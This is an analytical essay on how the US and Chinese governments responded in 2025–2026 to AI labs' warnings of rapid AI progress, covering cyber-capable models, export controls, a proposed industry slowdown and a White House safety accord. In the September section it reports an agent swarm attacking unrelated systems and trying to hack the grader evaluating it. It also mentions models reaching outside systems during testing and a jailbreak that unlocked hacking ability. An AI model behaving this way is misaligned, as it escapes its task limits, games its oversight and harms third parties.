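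Budgets are also slow, because American federal agencies start preparing them about a year and a half before they take effect. If an agency had immediately believed Anthropic's March 2025 forecast and planned for it in its next full budget, it would have received the money in October 2026, just when Anthropic expected powerful AI to arrive.

Controlling AI was a popular cause in the United States, so elections did not necessarily discourage politicians from preparing for something that voters could not yet see. In an October 2026 poll described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), 64 per cent of Americans thought that AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Two thirds disapproved of how Donald Trump was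 handling AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue, so it did not clearly help either party win votes.

Governments can also move quickly when they are frightened. In March 2020, Congress approved about $2 trillion of pandemic relief within weeks. People were already dying by then, but the labs want governments to prepare before harm is visible.

### The cost of acting on the belief

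Kannegieter lists what a government might do if it believed superintelligence was three years away, such as nationalising the labs, restricting foreign researchers or banning some large models. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. In the RAND exercise, players who wanted an aggressive response found that it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures.

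These downsides of acting are a good reason to want strong evidence first, but they don't affect whether a takeoff is coming. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that encourages work on AI risk, compares the situation to an aeroplane that 30 per cent of experts expect to explode. The experts' disagreement would not make it sensible to board. The comparison is a little unfair, since a passenger loses almost nothing by staying at home, while a country that stops building AI may fall behind one that continues.

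Some useful measures are cheap, however. If mishandling a takeoff would cost $10 trillion and an official gives takeoff a 7 per cent chance, a $1 billion programme to monitor the labs would need to cut the chance of mishandling by only one part in 700 to be worth its price. A government with serious doubts about the labs could still hire more testers, require the labs to report how much of their research AI was doing, and plan what to do if that share jumped. Officials who think a fast takeoff unlikely have good reason not to nationalise the labs, but no comparable reason to skip these measures.

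### Disbelief or silence

Officials may also believe more than they say. A president who announced that superintelligence was two years away could frighten markets, encourage China to speed up and face demands for a plan that did not exist. By Ben Buchanan's account, officials in the Biden White House took AGI more seriously than their public documents suggested. In 2025 JD Vance was willing to discuss a scenario in which AI escaped human control, though the Trump administration's AI plan left the subject out.

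Silence by itself is weak evidence, because officials would be quiet in either case. Their less visible choices are more informative:

| If officials believe but stay silent | If they do not believe |
|---|---|
| They quietly hire technical staff and build secure places to test models | They leave testing bodies small and short of money |
| They ask labs for internal data on automated research | They look mainly at sales and adoption |
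| They keep advanced chips from rivals even when it hurts trade | They trade chips for revenue or other concessions |
| They write emergency plans, some of them secret | They have nothing ready when a lab raises the alarm |

By these tests, Washington's behaviour in 2025 looked more like disbelief in short timelines than unspoken belief. It allowed sales of stronger chips to China and dropped automated AI development from its stated testing priorities. A few officials may have believed the timelines but lacked the power to change policy. Outsiders also would not see any secret plans, so memoirs and declassified papers may eventually change this judgement.

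### Which reasons apply in China

Chinese officials have much less to discount because few Chinese lab heads give short timelines. The shortest timelines come from American companies, and Beijing has an extra reason to distrust them because Anthropic has used its forecasts to argue for keeping chips from China. Alibaba also has a profit motive to predict rapid progress, since it sells computing power, but DeepSeek had less of one while a hedge fund paid for its research.

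The lack of a clear definition matters even more in China, where the official term for general AI can mean either AGI or an ordinary chatbot. Economic statistics may mislead Chinese officials at least as much as American officials, because those in China set adoption targets and reward provinces for meeting them. Secrecy is a different problem for the Party, which can order Chinese companies to open their records but has no such power over the American labs that have the strongest models.

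Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, though the five-year plan commits ministries and provinces to priorities that run until 2030. Because these leaders could pool chips or merge labs more easily than an American president could, their failure to do so is stronger evidence of disbelief in short timelines than similar inaction in Washington. *AI 2027* predicted that China would merge its AI projects and make computing power a top priority by mid-2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says this has probably not happened, since outsiders would most likely have heard of it. A shortage of chips may explain some of the restraint, but Beijing has also limited imports of the chips that Washington was willing to sell.

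## January–August 2026: dangerous cyber capabilities draw the US government in

When Dario Amodei published his 20,000-word essay *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026, most of Washington's plans still assumed that takeoff was far off. Amodei asked readers to imagine that 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared around 2027 and worked ten times as fast as everybody else. He wrote that any competent national security adviser would be alarmed, yet many American policymakers seemed to think there was nothing to worry about. He also wrote that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models, and he thought it might be building its own successors within one or two years.

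Amodei still rejected stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially. He called this "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on and he saw no way to enforce a promise from them to stop. He still wanted chip controls to give democracies time to build AI more carefully. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought Amodei's essay was more worth reading for its remedies than its warnings. But the rules Amodei proposed for AI companies were mild. He asked for laws requiring developers to disclose their safety practices, and wrote that anything much stronger should wait for better evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

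By June, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced in April. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed regulating frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

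Amodei's timeline was now slightly later than Anthropic's 2025 forecast of late 2026 or early 2027. He thought powerful AI was likely if progress continued for another year or two, which means between mid-2027 and mid-2028. He was as sure as ever that powerful AI would decide the balance of power, and compared a country that had it facing one three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. Three years is a much longer lead than the few months Leopold Aschenbrenner thought might be decisive, so the comparison does not depend on a fast takeoff. Amodei also objected to treating AI as a branch of trade policy aimed at spreading America's technology stack, which fairly describes the administration's export policy.

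Anthropic had meanwhile published its own figures on the feedback loop of AI helping to build AI. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reported on 4 June that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's systems in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic also tests each new model on the same task, speeding up the training code for a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

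Favaro and Clark's evidence on research judgement is weaker. They took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and had models suggest the next step. A second model, which was shown how the work turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of the previous November. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about a fifth of the time. Favaro and Clark expected people to keep setting the direction of research for now while AI did more and more of the rest.

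They thought the world should have the option of slowing or briefly pausing frontier development, and expected Anthropic to do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic was asking for a way to make a pause possible, though *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported this as a call for an industry-wide pause. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) pointed out that the word "China" never appears in Anthropic's piece. The omission is strange because authoritarian rivals had been Amodei's main reason in January for calling a halt untenable. Anthropic still would not stop unless its rivals did, but it now treated the lack of verification as a problem to work on, and Amodei returned to the subject in a September essay.

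### What Mythos could do

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic was privately warning senior officials in March that its Mythos model made large cyberattacks much more likely that year. The company announced the model publicly on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

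Anthropic gave access to the model only to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use so that they could fix their systems before attackers had a similar model.

British government testers confirmed much of this. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the testers could not be sure how the model would do against a well-protected one.

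Some sceptics still thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on 11 June, examined the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of one. On about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

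The gain in finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, but spending on looking for them had probably jumped too. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, had already scanned it with other AI tools. When they tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

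Seven months is a big jump for a single release, but weak evidence of a takeoff, since the next model could fall back to the trend. The source of Mythos's ability matters more, because Anthropic attributed it to general skill at programming and reasoning, which AI research also needs. An official could therefore see Mythos as a new kind of weapon, or as a sign that AI was becoming good enough to build AI.

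Officials could accept the danger from hacking much more easily than a forecast, because government testers could check it themselves and the harm would come within months. Anthropic had also kept its best model off general sale, which costs more than a warning. However, the restriction also advertised the model, and the partners would have to pay once their free use ran out. Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos* lists Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell among those who voiced concern.

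Parts of the government wanted the capability for themselves. Goldstein cites a report that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency (NSA) on offensive cyber operations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, writes that the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year because Anthropic would not let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

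### The May agreements and the June order

On 5 May the Commerce Department's testing centre, then still called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI that let it test their models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may also hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then see what a model could do for someone who got past its protections. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Trump's priorities.

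Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models in front of technology executives on 21 May, but he cancelled a few hours beforehand. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to PBS. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, cites reports that David Sacks, who had already left his post as AI adviser, had raised concerns.

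Trump signed an order without ceremony on 2 June. It is unclear how much he had changed it. The law firm King & Spalding cites a Politico report that a May draft had a 90-day review period, while the final text has one of up to 30 days, and BGR calls the order scaled back. But Pompilio (*White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, 2026) notes that the order is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. If Trump had refused to sign that same draft the day before, his objections made little difference to the text.

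The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives officials 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Officials develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
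4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that people who defend important systems get the model early.

SiliconANGLE (2026) used Mythos Preview to explain the new category, and the process resembles what Anthropic had done with that model on its own initiative. All of it is voluntary for developers. Trump also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. He told the homeland security secretary to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get defensive tools.

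### What the order leaves out

Amodei called the order an incremental step and asked for more:

| Amodei's proposal | Trump's order |
|---|---|
| Test for cyberattacks | Included, with a classified benchmark |
| Test for biological weapons | Absent |
| Test for loss of human control | Absent |
| Test for automated AI research | Absent |
| Make testing compulsory | Testing is voluntary |
| Let the government block a release | The order creates no power to license or approve models |

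The order does not contain the words AGI, superintelligence or self-improvement. The closest it comes to a forecast is a promise that the administration will keep working with industry "as these capabilities evolve". The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as cyber defence and a way to stay ahead in AI. The order does not revive Biden's test for automated AI development, although there was more reason to do so after Mythos.

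The timing of the review also suggests that officials were not thinking about takeoff. The government gets access shortly before a model goes to outside partners, so a lab that kept its best model for its own research would have no reason to start the 30-day review. Officials worried about recursive self-improvement would have asked labs to tell them about models they were already using internally.

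The order's title and statement of purpose are about advanced AI in general, but its drafters chose hacking ability as the only thing that makes a frontier model worth the government's attention. This is fairly good evidence that the White House had accepted a present danger without accepting the labs' forecast of what would come next. It is not conclusive, because an order about cybersecurity will leave other subjects out, and officials can hold beliefs that they do not put into executive orders. The CAISI agreements also cover national security more broadly.

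### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a limited group. The two models had the same underlying abilities, but Fable 5 had more safeguards. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the new order.

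Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government and Anthropic disagree about why this happened. Officials told Fox Business that experts at Amazon and five other companies had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking ability. One official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in its response. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the technique had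 found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models such as GPT-5.5 could also find. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials had first asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, without explaining the problem. Each account comes from an interested party, and most of the people quoted are anonymous.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

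Mayer Brown's lawyers found Lutnick's use of both new in several ways. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over such access. Lutnick also applied the regulation on military intelligence, which concerns particular countries, to all foreigners.

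The controls ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. Bove puts the partners at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. In a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer. The controls lasted 18 days, although press accounts vary between two weeks and about three.

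The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added safeguards. The company also promised to give its frontier models to the government before release and to assign staff to the government's security concerns. It would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

OpenAI avoided a similar letter by agreeing to limits in advance. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*; Mayer Brown). OpenAI called this a short-term step. The review in the June order was still formally voluntary, but after Anthropic had lost its best product for 18 days, refusing a review would have been a serious risk for any lab. Anthropic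 had a strong reason to avoid a second shutdown because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Complaints about the method

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that Lutnick had exceeded his legal powers. Lawyers at Mayer Brown warned that Lutnick's reasoning could extend to almost any company that lets foreigners use AI through the cloud. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) contrasts the directive with the administration's earlier boasts about removing export rules, and questions why Anthropic was the only target. It argues that without broader safety rules, the government's only tool may be private, one-off orders that leave industry and the public guessing about the threat.

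Anthropic made much the same complaint. It supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. It argued that a rule withdrawing any model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer knows how to prevent every such jailbreak.

The administration could have answered some of this by publishing its rules. The 60-day period in the June order ended on 1 August, and CBS News reported that the White House finalised its voluntary framework that month but did not make it public. Trump had ordered officials to classify the method for measuring cyber capabilities, which makes sense because a published test would help attackers and let developers train for it, but he had not told them to classify the framework. Companies outside the talks could not easily find out what the government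 expected of them, and nobody outside could check whether the framework covers anything besides hacking.

### How far the gap narrowed

By August the government had accepted that a commercial AI model could be dangerous enough to examine before release, and it had forced one off the market. This was a large change from the summer of 2025, when Sacks was celebrating that there had been no sudden jump. It also shows that the administration would sometimes put security ahead of sales.

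The June directive was aimed at outsiders who might misuse a model. It also briefly restricted research inside Anthropic, because foreign employees lost access. Lutnick restored their access to Mythos 5 two weeks later, while Fable 5 was still unavailable to the public. Officials who feared that AI would improve itself out of control would have worried about Anthropic's internal use of Mythos 5 at least as much as about misuse by outsiders. The administration had also approved H200 sales to China six months before it barred Canadians from using Fable 5, though those chips could help Chinese labs train their own hacking models.

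An official who sees AI mainly as a technology to be adopted could support everything the government did between May and August, because hospitals and banks will not rely on AI if it makes their computers easier to break into. That official would see Mythos as a security problem that good engineering could fix. Amodei saw it as the first of a series of dangers, with biological risks perhaps coming soon and serious risks from autonomous AI shortly after. The government would need to track how much AI research the models are doing to find out which view is right, but the June order provides only for measuring how well they hack.

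## September–December 2026: American labs ask to slow down and the White House refuses

In July, while the White House was working out how to test AI models for hacking ability, many of the people who build those models asked it for the means to slow AI development on purpose, in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. "Pacing" soon became the usual word for slowing down, especially by agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, counts 1,134 signatures, while the letter's own page lists 1,171. Senior leaders also signed, including Dario Amodei, chief scientists and company co-founders, according to the AI Daily Brief, a newsletter.

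OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in the second week of September. Stanciuc reports that he said no lab had solved alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed. Amodei published his own call for a slowdown on 12 September.

### Amodei's forecast and plan

In January Amodei still rejected even a substantial slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons why he changed his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also cited an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, the site for sharing models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the grader evaluating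 its work.

Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei worried that within six to twelve months (between March and September 2027), a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet. It would use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

This forecast is easier to use than Anthropic's earlier ones. It gives a date for a particular danger, so people don't have to agree on what AGI is. They also don't have to believe in takeoff, since a swarm could do this much harm without being superintelligent. An official who had accepted the danger from Mythos could accept this one too. But Amodei wrote only that such a swarm "could" exist by then, so he would not be wrong if none appeared.

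His plan had three steps, which he did not expect to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether the lab keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
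3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other labs. The other two steps depend on people Amodei does not control.

Amodei did not want labs to stop training models. He thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack. Studying them would have taught researchers little about how to prevent such behaviour. Current models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can learn from them. He believed an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk, if labs spent it on alignment.

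Gaining a year or two would require a large slowdown. If those abilities were 12 months away at full speed, labs would have to work at between a half and a third of that speed. If they were six months away, labs would have to work at between a third and a fifth. But if AI had recently doubled the labs' speed, half speed would only return them to their 2025 pace, which hardly anyone considered slow.

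### Rivals agree, and consumers sue

The essay came out on a Saturday morning. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with it. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) adds that Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated agreement. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chip sales might slow if the industry did, had dismissed the risks as overblown.

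Elon Musk and Altman supported Amodei despite having strong commercial reasons to mock him, which makes their support better evidence than a warning from one company. But they also had a reason to agree with him, because Anthropic was widely thought to be ahead, and a lab that is slightly behind benefits when the leader slows down.

An agreement between these companies to delay better AI models could violate American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade. If two carmakers agreed to delay better engines, for example, their customers could sue. Amodei therefore wanted the government to mediate, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover certain conversations about safety.

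Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four consumers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs built their complaint almost entirely from the executives' public statements. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They argue that paying subscribers may get worse products, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*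 (2026).

A few senators had already tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI companies to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, published 17 September). In October, the administration accused the companies of seeking an exemption to protect themselves from competition (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). By then the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, which went considerably further than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

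The labs may not have needed an antitrust exemption for much of what they wanted to do. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already allows room for joint safety work, with varying degrees of protection. Sharing a method for detecting a rogue agent is much easier to defend in court than agreeing on when to release the next model.

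### Trump and Sacks reject the request

Donald Trump had dismissed fears of human extinction on 10 September, before the essay appeared. On 13 September, at his golf resort in Ireland, he told reporters that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep the lead. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. He said "we can put guardrails", but complained that "negative forces" were warning of things that would never happen.

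The next day he phoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and called the warnings "a hoax". "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," he told the audience. He wrote on Truth Social that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

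It was a good question, but a hoax is not the only possible answer. Trump assumed that the executives had a hidden motive, so he learned almost nothing about AI from a warning that seemed to go against their own interests.

David Sacks, his former AI adviser, questioned the labs' motives in posts that Garekar quotes. He accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that favor established companies over newer ones. He said he would support any lab that found its unreleased models frightening enough to slow down, but told the labs to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that their motives could not be purely altruistic, because they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack.

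Trump plainly rejected the labs' warnings about losing control of AI, but his remarks are less clear about whether he shared the rest of their view. "Whoever wins AI, wins" is consistent with expecting a fast takeoff and a decisive advantage, and someone who expected those might refuse to slow down because the lead mattered so much. But Trump had let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, which makes it more likely that he had in mind a long contest over industry and markets.

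Politics also affected how the White House heard Amodei. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes a memo the reporters obtained, which was circulating in the White House in late September. A Trump political adviser from outside the White House wrote it to attack effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible through donations and careers. The memo names Amodei as one of the movement's builders, though he denies being a member. A senior official told the reporters that months earlier, when Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and the president, officials had advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. This suggests that the same forecast might have been better received from someone else, although Trump also dismissed similar appeals from Altman and Musk.

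### How good is the critics' case?

Sacks's point about permission is the hardest for Anthropic to answer. Amodei had wanted America to have a lead over China partly so that it could use some of that lead to work on safety. By the same reasoning, if Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, it could have used its own lead for safety without asking anyone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was instead preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market for its products.

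A lead of a few months would not give Anthropic the year or two that Amodei wanted, though. Once the lead was gone, Anthropic would have to speed up again or let a less careful lab set the pace. Each lab can slow down alone for a short time, but a long slowdown needs several labs to agree, and they may well need the government's permission to do that. The consumers' lawsuit showed that the legal risk was real. Sacks said the labs were free to slow down, but by opposing an exemption, the administration was making it harder for them to do so together.

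The liability argument is partly right. Fear of lawsuits would give a selfish company a reason to be careful, and a government that prefers light regulation could rely heavily on the courts. But courts award damages after the harm, and a lab that had caused hundreds of billions of dollars in harm might be unable to pay. A selfish motive for requesting a slowdown also doesn't make it a bad idea.

Regulatory capture is a real danger because the cost of following a rule often depends little on a company's size. Suppose hosting evaluators and documenting every training run costs $20 million a year. Anthropic would barely notice, while a start-up that had raised $30 million would have to close. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece written before the September essay, compares Amodei to a drug company that designs an approval process too expensive for generic drug makers.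 It quotes the entrepreneur Arnaud Bertrand's summary of Amodei's position on open models: "please, dear legislators, ban my competition".

Amodei and Sacks had already argued about this in August. As Fortune (2026) reported, Amodei replied that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tried hard to make proposals that slowed frontier companies down. The computing threshold in his June proposal would spare most start-ups, but the proposal would be much harder on a company that gives away a large model. Nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so a government with the power to reverse releases would in practice have to stop such a model before its release.

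Other critics think the labs asked for too little. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not think the AI industry can restrain itself. In a newsletter published on the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he discusses Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. METR's staff could find and report a problem at Anthropic, but they could not fine the company or halt a training run. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until better leadership arrives in Washington.

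These objections are strongest against letting the labs manage a slowdown by themselves. Karpf's is a reason for the government to do more. None of the critics showed that AI research was not accelerating, and Sacks did not really dispute that the unreleased models might be frightening.

### The White House Accord

Trump invited the executives to Washington, and on 29 September he and they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI, and Huang. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

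| Layer | Who runs it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways |
| Internal checks | A separate team in the company | Confirm that the controls and monitoring work and that somebody fixes the problems they find |
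| External audit | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls are working |
| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Receive reports from all of the above and make sure the company fixes the problems |

If a model in training breaks into another company's server, the monitoring in the first layer should catch it. If the monitoring fails, the internal team or the outside auditor should discover the failure, and the directors should then make sure the company fixes it. This would be a real improvement at a lab that had no such system. The wording about unintended hacking evidently came from experience, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing.

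All four layers concern how carefully a company builds its models, and none limits how fast it may improve them. A lab could fully comply with the Accord while its AI took over all of its research. The Accord also creates no legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

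Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". Sacks said that, thanks to Trump's leadership, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei got something close to his first step, an outside check on every large American lab, though a visiting auditor has less access than an evaluator with an employee's access would. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump's approval does not exempt them from antitrust law, but it would make it awkward for his officials to prosecute them for holding the meetings.

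### A new word for AI

That morning Trump also launched America.gov, an AI-powered website for federal services, and vowed not to "stifle" AI, which he expected to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. A few hours later he signed the order that makes "Super Intelligence" the government's word for AI. The White House (2026) titled it "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", coming close to claiming that superintelligence had arrived.

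The order does much less than its title suggests. It covers official communications, websites, reports and policy documents, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'*. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now, though Trump asked Congress to write the new term into law. Companies therefore had to follow the same federal AI rules on 30 September as on 28 September.

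Trump's order uses "super intelligence" for all AI, from a program that sorts letters at a federal agency to a system that could outthink every scientist alive. People who come to believe in superintelligence instead start to distinguish it from ordinary AI, because it calls for different preparations. Officials who adopt the order's term lose their usual word for what worries the labs. Some members of Congress have proposed banning superintelligent AI, which in the government's new vocabulary would mean banning all AI.

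Trump justified the word "superintelligence" by how it sounds. "It's not artificial, it's super," he said on 4 December, as quoted by Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. He had also called anyone who did not use the term "the enemy", yet some federal agencies were still writing "AI". His science adviser's 60 days to draft a legal definition had ended on 28 November, but Giella still found confusion about what the word meant.

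Trump added on 4 December that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". This was milder than "hoax", but he announced no new measure with it.

### The task force and the testing centre

By 4 October Trump had also announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group is better evidence of concern than the new word, because it takes up powerful people's time. Clayton's agencies can keep the labs' secrets and find out what Chinese labs are doing. Vance had read *AI 2027* and taken it seriously. The White House could use such a group to follow recursive self-improvement if it wanted to.

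The White House might instead have wanted a group to deal with cyberattacks on banks, which would explain Bessent's presence just as well. Knowing whether Clayton asks the labs how much of their research AI is doing would be useful evidence, but outsiders may not find out for years.

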